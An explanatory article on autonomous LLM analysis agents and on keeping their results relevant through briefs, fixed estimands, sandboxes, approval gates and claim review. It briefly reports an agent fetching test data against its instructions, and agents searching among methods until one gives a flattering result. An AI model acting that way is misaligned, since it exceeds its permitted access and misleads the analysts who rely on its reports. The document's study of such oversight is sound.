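# Keeping autonomous LLM analysis agents on relevant questions: steering and human review

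## What an exploring analysis agent does and what makes a result relevant

An analysis agent is a large language model (LLM) with access to a dataset and a place to run code. It plans an analysis, writes the program, reads the output and decides what to do next, and can continue for hours unsupervised. Research groups have tried such agents on data from biology, neuroimaging, astronomy, particle physics, economics and finance. The analyst is the person who assigns, steers or reviews the agent's work.

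Exploring agents are attractive because a dataset that took years to collect can usually answer more questions than its owners have had time to ask. But an agent that chooses its own questions produces many results that are statistically sound and of no use to anyone in the field. These results lack domain relevance, the degree to which a result bears on a question that people in the field have reason to ask.

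### One turn of the cycle

Suppose an analyst gives an agent records of 80,000 hip replacements from a group of hospitals, with one row per patient, a short description of every column, and a one-line brief, "find out what affects recovery". The agent starts with a hypothesis, which is a statement that relates variables in a stated context and that code run on the dataset can support or fail to support. One hypothesis might be that, among patients over 75, those who had a spinal anaesthetic went home sooner than those who had a general one. The context is age over 75, and the variables are the type of anaesthetic and the days in hospital.

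The agent then writes a plan in ordinary language (drop records with no discharge date, compare the stays, adjust for age and earlier illness) and a program that carries it out. Suppose the program prints a difference of 0.4 days in the predicted direction. The agent records the hypothesis as supported and adds the result to the text the model is given before it proposes the next hypothesis, which might involve the same comparison among diabetics or something about infections.

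Working systems divide this work among agents. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that ranks hypotheses by how far the test results shift the model's own belief in them. It uses several LLM agents with separate instructions: one writes the plan, one predicts the outcome, one writes the code, one reads the output, and a reviewer compares the finished analysis with the plan. The programming agent has up to six attempts to produce working code. If the reviewer rejects the result, another agent may revise the experiment once.

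In this system, a planning agent is instructed to think of a "creative and interesting" analysis of the data, and then another agent states a hypothesis about what that analysis will show. Planning the analysis first makes it easy to produce a sound test of something nobody asked. Two annotators from the team checked 175 experiments from a run on one dataset and judged just over 98% of them valid and a similar share faithfully programmed. An experiment counted as valid if the data allowed it and it bore on its hypothesis, whether or not anyone needed the answer.

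### Who supplies the question

In a goal-driven run, the analyst supplies a research question and the agent looks for a hypothesis that answers it. In open-ended exploration, the agent has only the data, or a broad objective, and picks its own questions until the budget runs out. The two overlap when a goal is very broad. For example, "Find out what affects recovery" is formally a goal, but it rules out very little of what the hip table contains.

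*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of autonomy for agents that work with data, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars.

| Level | The agent's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Does all the work |
| L1 | Answers prompts, suggests code | Runs and checks the suggestions |
| L2 | Runs code and tools, reacts to errors | Designs the sequence of steps |
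| L3 | Builds the whole sequence for a goal such as "analyze customer churn" | Supervises |
| L4 | Finds problems worth investigating and works on them | Receives the results |
| L5 | Invents new methods | None |

A goal-driven run is L3 work, or L2 if the analyst has fixed the steps. In open-ended exploration, the agent chooses the problem, which is the defining feature of L4, but it lacks the reliability that L4 presupposes. Zhu and colleagues found no system that fully met even L3, partly because their L3 also covers tasks such as database tuning, which an agent with one clean table never has to do. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) still describe fully realized L4 and L5 agents as speculative in *Data Agents*, a conference tutorial built on the same scale. An exploring agent therefore picks its own questions but still needs a supervisor, which an L4 agent would not.

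In the survey by Zhu and colleagues, an L3 agent is given its task, while an L4 agent derives a task T′ from the data D, the computing environment E and the language models M. They write this step as Discover(D, E, M) → T′. None of these inputs represents the field, its open questions or the people who will read the result, so the derived task could be irrelevant to them. Any information about which questions matter to researchers in the field has to come from the models' training or from documents that somebody has given the agent access to.

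Research on these agents has concentrated on goal-driven analysis. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) reviewed tests of LLMs in data science and found that most measure work towards a preset objective. Few cover exploratory activities such as working out which goals the data could serve or relating results back to those goals. The tests also tend to be designed for either an assistant or a fully autonomous agent, with little in between. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) mapped 45 systems onto six stages of a data-science project and found that most neglect business understanding, the part of the first stage in which someone decides what the analysis is for.

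### How many analyses one table allows

Suppose the hip dataset has 6 outcomes (days in hospital, pain, walking distance, infection, readmission, later falls) and 20 columns that might predict them. The agent can look at 5 groups of patients: everyone, women, men, the over-75s and diabetics. It can choose among 4 rules for cleaning the data, 5 statistical models and 3 sets of variables to adjust for. One full set of such choices is a specification, and the number of specifications is

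6 × 20 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 36,000.

Agarwal and colleagues gave their system a budget of 500 tests per dataset, which would cover 1.4% of these 36,000 combinations. The first three numbers multiply to 600 distinct questions and the last three to 60 ways of answering each, so 500 tests are too few to test every question even once. At the reported average of 75 seconds per hypothesis, 500 tests take about ten hours, and the full set would take about a month.

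The count is also conservative. If the agent studies predictors two at a time, 20 single columns become 190 pairs and the total rises to 342,000. AutoDiscovery's instructions also encourage the planning agent to build new variables from existing columns and to restrict tests to subsets of the data, which leaves no practical limit on the number of possible tests.

Agarwal and colleagues also wrote a search program that, without an LLM, tests up to a million subsets of a table in under ten minutes using simple ready-made statistics. Somebody still has to read the results, so choosing which analyses to run and which results to show matters more than the speed of any one analysis.

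### P-values and many tests

The usual first filter is the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no relationship and the test's assumptions held. Many fields treat a result as statistically significant when p is below 0.05. By that rule, a test of a relationship that does not exist still comes out significant one time in twenty, so 500 such tests yield about 25 false findings on average. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem.

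The simplest way to correct for multiple testing is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0001 for 500 tests. Less strict methods allow some false findings but limit their expected share of all reported findings. Both approaches need a complete count of tests, including those the agent ran and then dropped. Retries complicate the count because a retry that only fixes a typo is not a new test, but one that changes the model after a weak result is.

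None of this shows whether a result is relevant. If the 80,000 patients are split into two equal groups and their stays have a standard deviation of two days, a difference of an hour and a half between the groups' average stays gives a p-value of about 0.00001, well under the stricter threshold. That difference is of little use to a hospital that sends patients home once a day, after the morning round. Ranking results by p-value can even push irrelevant ones to the top, because the strongest relationships in a table are often true by definition or already known to everyone in the field.

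### Valid, new, surprising and relevant

The agent might report from the hip data that patients who stayed longer received more hospital meals. This result is valid, because the relationship is real and the test was right, but anyone could have predicted it without the data, since hospitals feed patients throughout their stay.

An agent might report that nurses on the east ward wait four minutes longer than nurses on the west ward between a patient's second and third blood-pressure readings. This may well be new, and a literature search would find no paper on it. But you can't tell from the search alone whether nobody had thought of the question or nobody cared about it.

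A third, surprising result is that patients who had their operation after the first of March are three centimetres taller than those who had it before. The likely cause is a new measuring rod. The records office would want to know about this, but a surgeon who asks about recovery learns nothing from it. Whether a result is relevant therefore depends on the field and the question.

An agent might find that patients who stood up on the day of surgery went home a day earlier than equally ill patients who first stood the day after. Ward staff decide when patients first stand, so they have a reason to ask whether the timing matters. The finding would surprise few of them, but it doesn't have to be new to be relevant. It might even be wrong, if the patients who stood early were fitter in ways the records do not show. The question would still be worth asking, and a well-run test that found no difference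 would be useful too. Relevance depends largely on the question, so a person who knows the field can often judge it before any code has run, but judging validity requires the analysis.

### The same problem before LLMs

Data mining researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s with association rules, statements of the form "for 90% of the rows, if these columns have the value 1, so does that one". Programs could efficiently find very large numbers of these rules. *Finding interesting rules from large sets of discovered association rules* (1994) addresses the difficulty of browsing them all by offering templates in which the user describes the structure of an interesting rule.

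*Are We Really Discovering "Interesting" Knowledge From Data?* (Freitas, 2006) gives examples of rules found by data mining. Rules from a census dataset included "men don't give birth" and that five-year-olds do not work, both highly accurate. In another project, the user found only 220 of 29,050 rules (less than 1%) interesting or unexpected.

Researchers responded with measures of "interestingness". *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery* (Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, 1995) divided these into objective and subjective measures. Objective measures depend only on the structure of a pattern and on the data, such as how often two things occur together. Subjective measures also depend on the person looking at the pattern, who may find it interesting because it is unexpected or actionable, meaning they can do something with it.

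Silberschatz and Tuzhilin held that whether a result is surprising and whether someone can act on it are in general independent. If only 8% of the students on a course return their evaluation forms, where 60% to 90% is normal, the head of department will be surprised but has no control over response rates. Another year of good ratings for a good teacher surprises nobody, but the head can use it to nominate the teacher for an award. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin also thought, however, that most unexpected patterns would turn out to be actionable. They made this distinction thirty years before anyone scored an LLM's hypotheses by surprise.

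Objective measures are easier to compute, but they are poor at predicting what people find interesting. In one experiment that Freitas reviews, researchers compared 39 of them with a user's ratings of rules from hepatitis data. The best correlation was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A second group tried 11 measures on eight datasets, with one user for each dataset, and no measure did well on all eight.

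Subjective measures have a different drawback, since somebody must first write down what the user knows and wants. KEFIR, a 1990s system for health-insurance claims, scored each finding by the money that a corrective action would probably save. According to Silberschatz and Tuzhilin, this worked because the types of finding were fixed in advance and an expert had given each action a probability of success. Freitas hoped that text mining might one day extract the background knowledge from published papers instead. An LLM has already been trained on much of that literature, so people have less background knowledge to write down, but the training data is unlikely to include what a particular group of surgeons needs to find out this year.

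### Where a person can act

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin wrote that a measure of interest could serve as a filter that sorts patterns after the search, or as an engine within the search that keeps the program from generating uninteresting ones. They preferred the engine because it saves work. An analysis agent works in steps and leaves a record in plain language, so people or programs can intervene at more points than they could with a rule miner. Steering is any influence, human or automatic, on which hypotheses or methods the agent takes up next.

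An analyst can start steering the agent before the run. In the hip data, fixing a single set of adjustment variables cuts 36,000 specifications to 12,000, and removing the columns on meals and measuring rods rules out whole families of useless questions. During the run, the agent can use a score to choose which hypothesis to test next, and the analyst can choose what the score rewards. Between rounds, the agent can stop at a gate, where it must wait for a person to approve the next step. An analyst who follows the work as it happens can also interrupt, for instance when the agent has mistaken a column of dates for ages.

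The run leaves a trace, the stored record of the agent's actions, code, intermediate results and reasons. A reviewer can check a claim against this trace. If the claim is that early standing shortens the stay, the reviewer can also analyze the data in the other 59 ways and see how often the answer changes.

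## Why unconstrained exploration produces irrelevant results

Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of the research organisation FutureHouse, released an exploring agent called Kosmos in November 2025. Kosmos is a useful first case because its developers published both an accuracy check and a description of how its runs go wrong.

### How a Kosmos run works

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, which can be as broad as understanding why some neurons are vulnerable in ageing. The system, described in a technical report by Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks. Some tasks go to agents that write and run analysis code, and others go to agents that search for and read papers. One agent's work on one task is called a rollout. When the rollouts finish, the system adds summaries of their results to a "world model", a structured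 record that later tasks draw on. It then queries this record to propose tasks for the next cycle.

The world model works around the limit on how much text an LLM can take in at once. In an average run, 166 analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts together execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. A run can last up to 12 hours. Once the system judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports, citing either a paper or a code notebook for every statement.

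In one run, an agent analyzed measurements of brain chemicals from three groups of five or six mice. Its objective was to identify chemical changes that might explain an earlier finding that cooling protects mouse brains from injury. Its first comparisons of the groups pointed to nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. In later tasks, it focused on these and concluded that cooled brains recycle more of them. Human researchers had reached the same conclusion in a then-unpublished manuscript, and nine of the fifteen chemicals that changed most were the same in both analyses.

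Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were also making new nucleotides. This was a sensible follow-up question, but Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle it, because they contained levels at one moment and no rates of production.

### What the accuracy check covered

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists ran their own analyses or literature searches, without seeing the code or paper that Kosmos had cited.

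| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

These counts are inferred from the percentages in the paper. Synthesis statements interpret an analysis in light of the literature to explain what a result means. They were the least reliable, but 19 statements are too few to say by how much. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

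The evaluators judged whether each statement was accurate, so a statement could pass even if it was of no use to the people who owned the data. The best evidence on the relevance of Kosmos's findings comes from its makers' experience. In announcing the system, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that it often goes down rabbit holes or chases "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings", and that this is more likely the longer a run continues. They often run the system several times on one objective to sample the different directions it might take.

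### Longer runs and valuable findings

The scientists who tried Kosmos gave a more favourable account. Mitchener and colleagues asked academic groups to assess its output after 5, 10 and 20 cycles, and the groups counted more valuable findings in longer runs. The groups also estimated that the findings of a 20-cycle run would have taken them 6.14 months on average. A broad objective sometimes led to a useful finding too. In the run on ageing neurons, Kosmos found that cells affected early in Alzheimer's disease lose some of the enzymes that keep an "eat me" signal off the cell surface as they age. The team saw a similar decrease in data from human patients.

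These results are consistent with the makers' warning, because the number of valuable findings can rise while their share falls. If a run returns three valuable findings among ten, and later six among forty, its yield has doubled, but the valuable share has dropped from 30% to 15% and the output is much more tedious to read. Mitchener and colleagues don't report the number of worthless findings.

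The time estimates have a similar weakness. The groups' estimate roughly doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles quadrupled, so the first five cycles were worth about as much of the scientists' time as the next fifteen. Mitchener and colleagues also made a second estimate from the amount of work done, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis:

(1,500 × 0.25 hours) + (166 × 2 hours) = 707 hours, or about 4.1 months.

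This total includes the full time spent on every dead end. A scientist who followed the same dead ends would need four months, but a good one would have abandoned some of them in the first week.

The tests stopped at 20 cycles. Rodriques and Hinks expect that the value might begin to fall in much longer runs, and they think better language models will likely be needed to prevent this.

### Significance in large tables

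Some irrelevant findings arise simply from running many tests. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) removes nearly all the false findings that 500 tests would produce, but it leaves real relationships that are too weak to matter.

Take a correlation of r = 0.02 in a table of n = 100,000 rows. The test statistic is

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²)) = 0.02 × √(99,998 / 0.9996) ≈ 6.3,

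which gives a p-value of about 0.00000000025. That is far below the corrected threshold of 0.0001. The share of variance the relationship explains is r², or 0.04%. If the outcome is days in hospital, with a standard deviation of two days, knowing the predictor reduces the typical error of a forecast by about 35 seconds.

The larger the table, the weaker the relationships that survive. This is the smallest correlation that passes the corrected threshold at different sizes:

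| Rows | Smallest correlation that passes | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.015% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.0015% |

In hospital records, the main danger is finding relationships that are real but trivial. Nearly every column is weakly related to nearly every other through age, illness or the habits of a particular ward, and with enough rows these relationships become statistically significant. With 17 mice, a trivial relationship has almost no chance of reaching significance, and the main danger is a false positive.

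Requiring a minimum effect size as well would remove many trivial results, but also some important ones. Suppose that half of 100,000 hip patients receive an extra dose of a cheap antibiotic, and that 0.6% of them develop an infection, compared with 1% of the others. The correlation between the dose and infection is again about 0.02. If the extra dose caused the difference, it prevented 200 infections. So two results can have the same correlation and p-value even though a surgeon would act on one and ignore the other.

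### What the dataset leaves out

The antibiotic result matters because an infected hip is serious, the drug is cheap and surgeons can prescribe it. None of these facts are in the table, and no calculation on the table alone could recover them. A hospital's surgeons and its finance office will also want different findings from the same rows. The table therefore certainly lacks some of the information needed to judge relevance. It is harder to establish how many of an agent's irrelevant results this explains, since the model has knowledge of its own and can look things up.

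Access to the literature does not seem to be enough to keep an agent on relevant questions. Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers in a run and still pursues irrelevant findings. Papers record what other groups have found, but they're a poor guide to what a particular group would do differently depending on the result.

The largest body of relevant evidence is scientists' ratings of LLM-generated ideas. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey of scientists who had recently written preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Models generated ideas from each scientist's own paper, and 6,749 scientists rated the ideas for novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true, and said whether they favoured adopting them. The models did worst in fields with many competing approaches, where the interpretation of a result depends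 on context and theories keep changing.

Evans also tested whether automated evaluators could stand in for the scientists. The evaluators agreed only weakly with them, and giving models retrieved documents or telling them to adopt a scientist's persona helped only marginally. A fairly small model trained on the scientists' own ratings did better, beating the leading models by up to 27% and coming close to the consistency among human peer reviewers. This suggests that people can supply at least part of what the models lack, and that prompting alone isn't enough to elicit it.

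The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probability above novelty, so a model trained on their ratings may learn what is familiar to them as well as what is relevant. The ideas also came from papers. An agent that starts from a table has less context, which probably makes the problem worse, but Evans did not test this.

The survey also found that no model proposed a null hypothesis without prompting, whereas human researchers did so more freely. This would be a real gap in an analysis agent. An agent that only looks for differences would never propose that standing up on the day of surgery makes no difference to the length of stay, a hypothesis that ward staff could use.

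### Finding the right variable and the wrong hypothesis

An agent can also choose a promising column and then fail to learn anything specific about it. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), a paper from Virginia Tech and Amazon, measures this with a benchmark called OpenHypBench.

The researchers generated artificial tables because nobody has a full list of the true causes in real data to compare an agent's findings against. They took the column names, data types and value distributions from 15 public datasets on subjects such as lending, schooling and health. For each dataset they wrote a structural causal model, a set of equations for how the columns affect each other and the outcome, and used it to generate between one and ten million rows. Together, the equations contain 351 planted mechanisms. Some begin only above a threshold, some apply to one subgroup, and some reverse direction when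 the data are split into groups. Each table has 53 to 65 columns, including decoys that correlate with real causes but have no effect of their own.

The agent receives the table and the name of the outcome, but never the equations. It has to state which variables matter, the form, direction and size of the effect, and whom it applies to. In one example from the paper, going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the probability of churn (the customer leaving) by six percentage points for all customers.

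To check such a claim, the evaluator changes the variable inside the hidden equations and recalculates everything that depends on it, using 60,000 pairs of simulated cases. The measured effect is

τ = E[Y | do(T = t₁), c] − E[Y | do(T = t₀), c].

Y is the outcome, T is the variable, t₀ and t₁ are the two values being compared, c is the group the claim applies to, and E is the average. The "do" notation means that the evaluator sets the value of T instead of selecting customers who already have that value, because those customers also differ in other ways. The claimed effect size must also be within 10% of the measured one, so a claim of seven points fails if the true effect is six.

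The same paper introduces HypAgent, an agent that searches in rounds. Applied to the hip data, a round might go as follows. Suppose the agent has already accepted that older patients stay longer. It first subtracts the part of each patient's stay that age predicts, so that "retired patients stay longer" no longer looks like a discovery. The LLM then proposes other columns, and the program scores each one by how much of the remaining variation it accounts for:

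s(T) = Var(E[Ỹ | bin(T)]) / Var(Ỹ).

Here Ỹ is what remains of the outcome, and bin(T) divides the column into ranges or categories. A score of 0.03 means differences between these bins account for 3% of the remaining variation. The highest-scoring column, perhaps the type of anaesthetic, goes on to refinement, the last stage. There the agent examines subgroups, looks for a second column that changes the effect, and adjusts for confounders, variables that could produce the relationship by influencing both the column and the outcome.

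The researchers compared HypAgent with eight other methods. Precision is the share of a method's hypotheses that the evaluator confirmed, recall is the share of planted mechanisms that the method found, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypAgent | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
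| LLM without access to code | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Correlation mining | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Correlation mining did so badly partly because a correlation does not specify the conditions and effect size that the benchmark requires. It is more surprising that AutoDiscovery scored close to an LLM that could not run code. *Searching for What Matters* suggests that AutoDiscovery's preference for surprising results may lead it to pursue unexpected associations rather than valid but unsurprising causes.

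HypAgent missed 172 of the planted mechanisms. In 53 cases it never identified the relevant variable. In the other 119 (69% of the misses), it identified the variable but gave the wrong form (87 cases) or the wrong size (32). In a hospital dataset, for example, it might report that anaesthetic type is related to length of stay when the effect is confined to patients over 75. That would tell an anaesthetist who already suspected a relationship nothing new.

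Removing refinement lowered F1 from 0.49 to 0.15 and increased the number of unsupported hypotheses by 58.5%. Removing the step that picks the best-scoring column lowered F1 by 0.11. HypAgent's F1 also fell from 0.61 with 50 columns to 0.45 with 100, as the extra columns gave the agent more places to look. Increasing the number of rows from ten thousand to ten million raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.61, because the agent had more evidence for testing each hypothesis.

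OpenHypBench shows that agents often stop before reaching a specific, correct hypothesis. It is less direct evidence about relevance, because the agent is told which outcome to explain and every planted mechanism counts equally, however dull. Vague hypotheses probably also account for many of the useless findings in real runs, but the benchmark cannot confirm this.

### Finishing the task and keeping the first attempt

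Developers at Posit, a data analysis software company, offer one explanation for why agents don't refine their work more without being prompted, even though refinement helps so much. In the description of a conference talk, they argue that data analysis requires a willingness to pause and question a conclusion, while model developers optimize leading models to complete tasks. That focus on completion suits programming better, because programmers can usually write tests to check whether their code works.

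The design of some analysis agents may add to the effect. AutoDiscovery can retry an analysis that crashes or departs from the plan, but it does not retry a correct analysis of a pointless question.

Posit's description gives no measurements, but tests by Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, are consistent with it. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. For example, they could suggest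 promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into feasible experiments.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of a second round in November 2026, which covered newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings.

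Picking out key findings is close to what an analyst needs from an exploring agent, and the people who would have used the work judged its relevance. The weakness also persisted in models that score at the top of general benchmarks. However, the evidence comes from one organisation and a small set of tasks, most of which did not involve exploring a dataset. The results show that models rely on first attempts. Training for completion is a plausible explanation, but the results do not establish it.

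A larger budget may not solve the problem either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best agent achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. Inventing such a technique is very different from analyzing hospital records, but in both tasks the agent must decide which line of work deserves more effort.

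### Early choices in a long run

Each step an exploring agent takes depends on the record of its earlier steps, so a poor choice can affect everything that follows. Hong, Burnham and Bye describe how this can begin. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their limit on output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

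A colleague who read the settings would probably spot the low limit. In a long autonomous run, however, the next agent may see only a summary of the models' 22% failure rate, and it could reasonably propose five experiments to explain it. Kosmos passes summaries between cycles in this way. In HypAgent, later rounds depend even more directly on earlier ones, because each accepted hypothesis changes the outcome that later rounds try to explain. If the agent accepts a wrong hypothesis, it subtracts the wrong quantity from every patient's length of stay.

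A small calculation shows how this could produce both the rising count of valuable findings and the growing number of rabbit holes. Suppose a line of inquiry has a 5% chance of going astray in each cycle and never recovers once it does. The chance that it is still on course is 77% (0.95⁵) after 5 cycles and 36% after 20. The expected number of useful cycles rises from 4.3 to 12.2, so a longer run yields more, but the useful share of the work drops from 86% to 61%.

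The 5% figure is invented, and the assumption that a run never recovers is too harsh. Kosmos pursues several lines at once, so one bad choice doesn't necessarily ruin the whole run, although a mistaken summary in the shared record could affect every line. Later steps inherit earlier choices because of how these systems work, but how often this does serious damage is unknown, since neither Kosmos's developers nor Epoch measured it. The damage in any one run depends heavily on when somebody notices the problem. If a 20-cycle run goes wrong in cycle 3, an analyst who stops it there avoids running the remaining 17 cycles and reading their results.

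## Limiting in advance which analyses the agent may run

An analyst can avoid some wasted cycles by setting limits before the run starts. The weakest limit is a written instruction, which works only if the agent follows it. The strongest is a computing environment that makes forbidden actions impossible. But the limits that are easiest to enforce mostly concern files, tools and methods, and an agent that respects all of them can still investigate a useless question.

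### Written briefs

Practitioners generally advise analysts to be specific in their instructions to the agent. Zerve, which sells a data-analysis platform, gives a sample brief for analyzing *Titanic* passenger records. The brief includes the research question (whether age and class affected survival), an instruction to summarize the data before comparing groups, and a rule for filling in missing ages. In *How to Do Agentic Data Science*, Ma (2026) recommends clear goals, a structured project, logs and diagnostic plots.

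Naming the decision that depends on the answer also helps in business analytics. *The Agentic Data Science Research Lab*, an interview with Thomas Wiecki of PyMC Labs, presents better decisions, rather than faster coding, as the reason to use agents. A brief for the hip data could state that the hospitals are deciding whether to pay for physiotherapists at weekends, that the outcome of interest is days in hospital, and that a difference of less than half a day would not change the decision. This would rule out reports on blood-pressure readings and measuring rods.

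A brief fails if the agent ignores it or if the analyst did not foresee the problem. One agent, for example, fetched test data even though its instructions prohibited this. The evidence for detailed briefs is mostly practitioners' experience, and Zerve has a commercial interest in recommending them.

### A fixed question and quantity

The analyst can go further and fix the estimand, the exact quantity the analysis must estimate. In the hip data, this might be the difference in average stay between patients over 75 who had a spinal anaesthetic and those who had a general one, adjusted for age and earlier illness. Fixing it leaves 20 of the 36,000 possible specifications (four cleaning rules times five models).

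Even so, the agent can try methods until one gives a flattering answer. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system that puts LLM agents under rules for analyzing brain scans. In one project, the fixed question was how well connections between brain regions predict people's cognitive scores. The agent tried 116 prediction methods, and the best reached a correlation of 0.487 between predicted and actual scores. The researcher then froze a closely related method to prevent further adjustments and tested it on repeated splits of the data. The median correlation was 0.332. The best result from so many attempts usually overstates how well a method works, but the search may not explain the whole drop, because the second test also used fewer people and a stricter procedure.

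Fixing the question also rules out open-ended exploration, so it suits an analyst who knows what to ask but not one who hopes the agent will find something new.

### Restricted tools and data

Analysts can also control what the agent can access. Databricks, a data-platform company, limits its Genie Code agent to the data and operations the user has permission for. *The AI Neuroscientist* (2026) describes an agent for analyzing brain recordings that must use supplied tools and follow a strict order of phases.

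Permissions mainly protect confidential data, so somebody also has to remove data that the agent would misuse in its analysis. *Towards Human-Guided, Data-Centric LLM Co-Pilots* (Saveliev, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which an LLM assistant has to predict patients' outcomes and keeps two columns, "Event Category" and "Alive Status", that largely record the outcome itself. The resulting model looks exceptionally accurate but is useless in practice, because nobody can fill in those columns for a patient whose outcome is still unknown. A clinician could have removed both columns in a minute. The paper's system asks experts for this kind of guidance and gives the agent established data-cleaning tools.

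A list of permitted tools can be too broad, since an agent can use a sound regression to answer a pointless question. It can also be too narrow. If the list contains only straight-line models, for example, the agent can't discover that stays lengthen sharply after age 80 but hardly at all before.

### Machine-checked rules and sandboxes

A program can enforce a rule regardless of what the LLM does. *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre in Seattle, recommends that an analysis pipeline halt at the first sign of unexpected inputs. For the hip data, a rule might stop the run if any discharge date is earlier than the operation date. Such rules catch only the errors someone anticipated, so this one would miss a hospital that recorded stays in hours instead of days.

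A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that blocks certain actions. Brain Researcher's sandbox restricts which files a tool can reach, cuts off its network access and discards temporary changes. This can stop an agent from downloading hidden test data or overwriting the original records. The protection fails when someone grants an exception, and Brain Researcher allows exceptions, with extra logging, for tools that need wider file access. Even a perfect sandbox would not stop an agent from running thousands of pointless regressions.

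### How Brain Researcher settles a plan

Brain Researcher combines most of these limits and works with ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code. For example, a researcher might ask it whether brain connectivity predicts a behavioural score.

The LLM first turns the request into a structured record of the type of analysis, the data it needs and the output it should produce. The system then searches a registry of 2,089 specifications of the inputs, outputs and requirements of neuroimaging tools. It also searches a knowledge graph, a database that links publications, datasets and methods and includes conditions under which a method is known to fail. The LLM can choose among the options returned but cannot invent a tool or override a block.

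Next, the system checks that the necessary files exist. For this question, they are the connectivity data, the behavioural scores, other participant characteristics and a file that assigns each participant to a training or test group.

It then turns the general rules into checks on this particular plan. Breaking a hard constraint makes an analysis invalid. For example, the program must use only the training group to select connections, or information about the test group leaks into the model. Soft constraints cover choices that experts dispute, such as whether to remove the average signal of the whole brain. Here the system asks for results with and without the step, or for a caveat.

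The researcher then approves, changes or rejects the plan before any analysis runs. Particle physicists similarly need approval before they look at the decisive data. If the file assigning participants to groups is missing, the plan goes back for revision. In autonomous runs, an automated critic can take the researcher's place, following a policy set in advance.

In the full procedure, the system also writes a commitment card before the analysis. The card records the claim, its scope, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success and failure. The system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the card, so a reviewer can later detect a change of plan.

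### What the agent may claim

After the run, a review layer checks the logs and output files against the rules, without relying on the LLM's own account of what happened. It then writes a claim card with one of six states. The rules below come from Chen and colleagues, and the examples apply them to the hip data.

| State | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Holds in most admissible specifications, no single defensible choice reverses it, and it passes every required check | Early standing goes with shorter stays under nearly all methods |
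| Qualified | Holds only under named conditions | The difference appears only in patients under 80 |
| Revised | Failed a check, so the researchers changed the target, measurement or validation plan and tested again | Discharge dates prove unreliable, so the team uses billing records |
| Blocked | Too little data or a flaw in the design keeps an exploratory result from counting as confirmed | Only seven diabetics received the new implant |
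| Rejected | Fails the statistical or replication test | The type of anaesthetic makes no detectable difference |
| Deferred | Passes internal tests but not yet the requirements of the next stage | The plan requires a second group of hospitals |

The review also does not allow a relationship found in one dataset to be described as causal, or a prediction that works within one study as a clinical test.

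In a search for links between cocaine addiction and brain connectivity in 138 people, the system rejected all five associations that the researchers had specified in advance. An exploratory screen of 70 combinations produced no results that survived correction for multiple testing, and the system blocked the screen from counting as confirmatory evidence. In a review of 21 papers on social cognition, the agent proposed that a region at the front of the brain works differently across cultures. The system blocked this claim too, because the groups compared had six to eight entries each, fewer than the recommended minimum of 17.

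None of the six states records whether a claim is relevant. Chen and colleagues let the researcher decide which questions are worth asking, because they don't think anyone can reduce that decision to formal rules.

### What the benchmarks measured

The first benchmark tested whether agents pick the right tool for 60 neuroimaging analysis requests. The team decided the acceptable answers beforehand. Seven models attempted every request with and without Brain Researcher. Their first choice was correct 93.6% of the time with it and 23.3% without it, and all seven improved. A separate score for whether the chosen route was complete enough to run rose from 47.4% to 76.1%.

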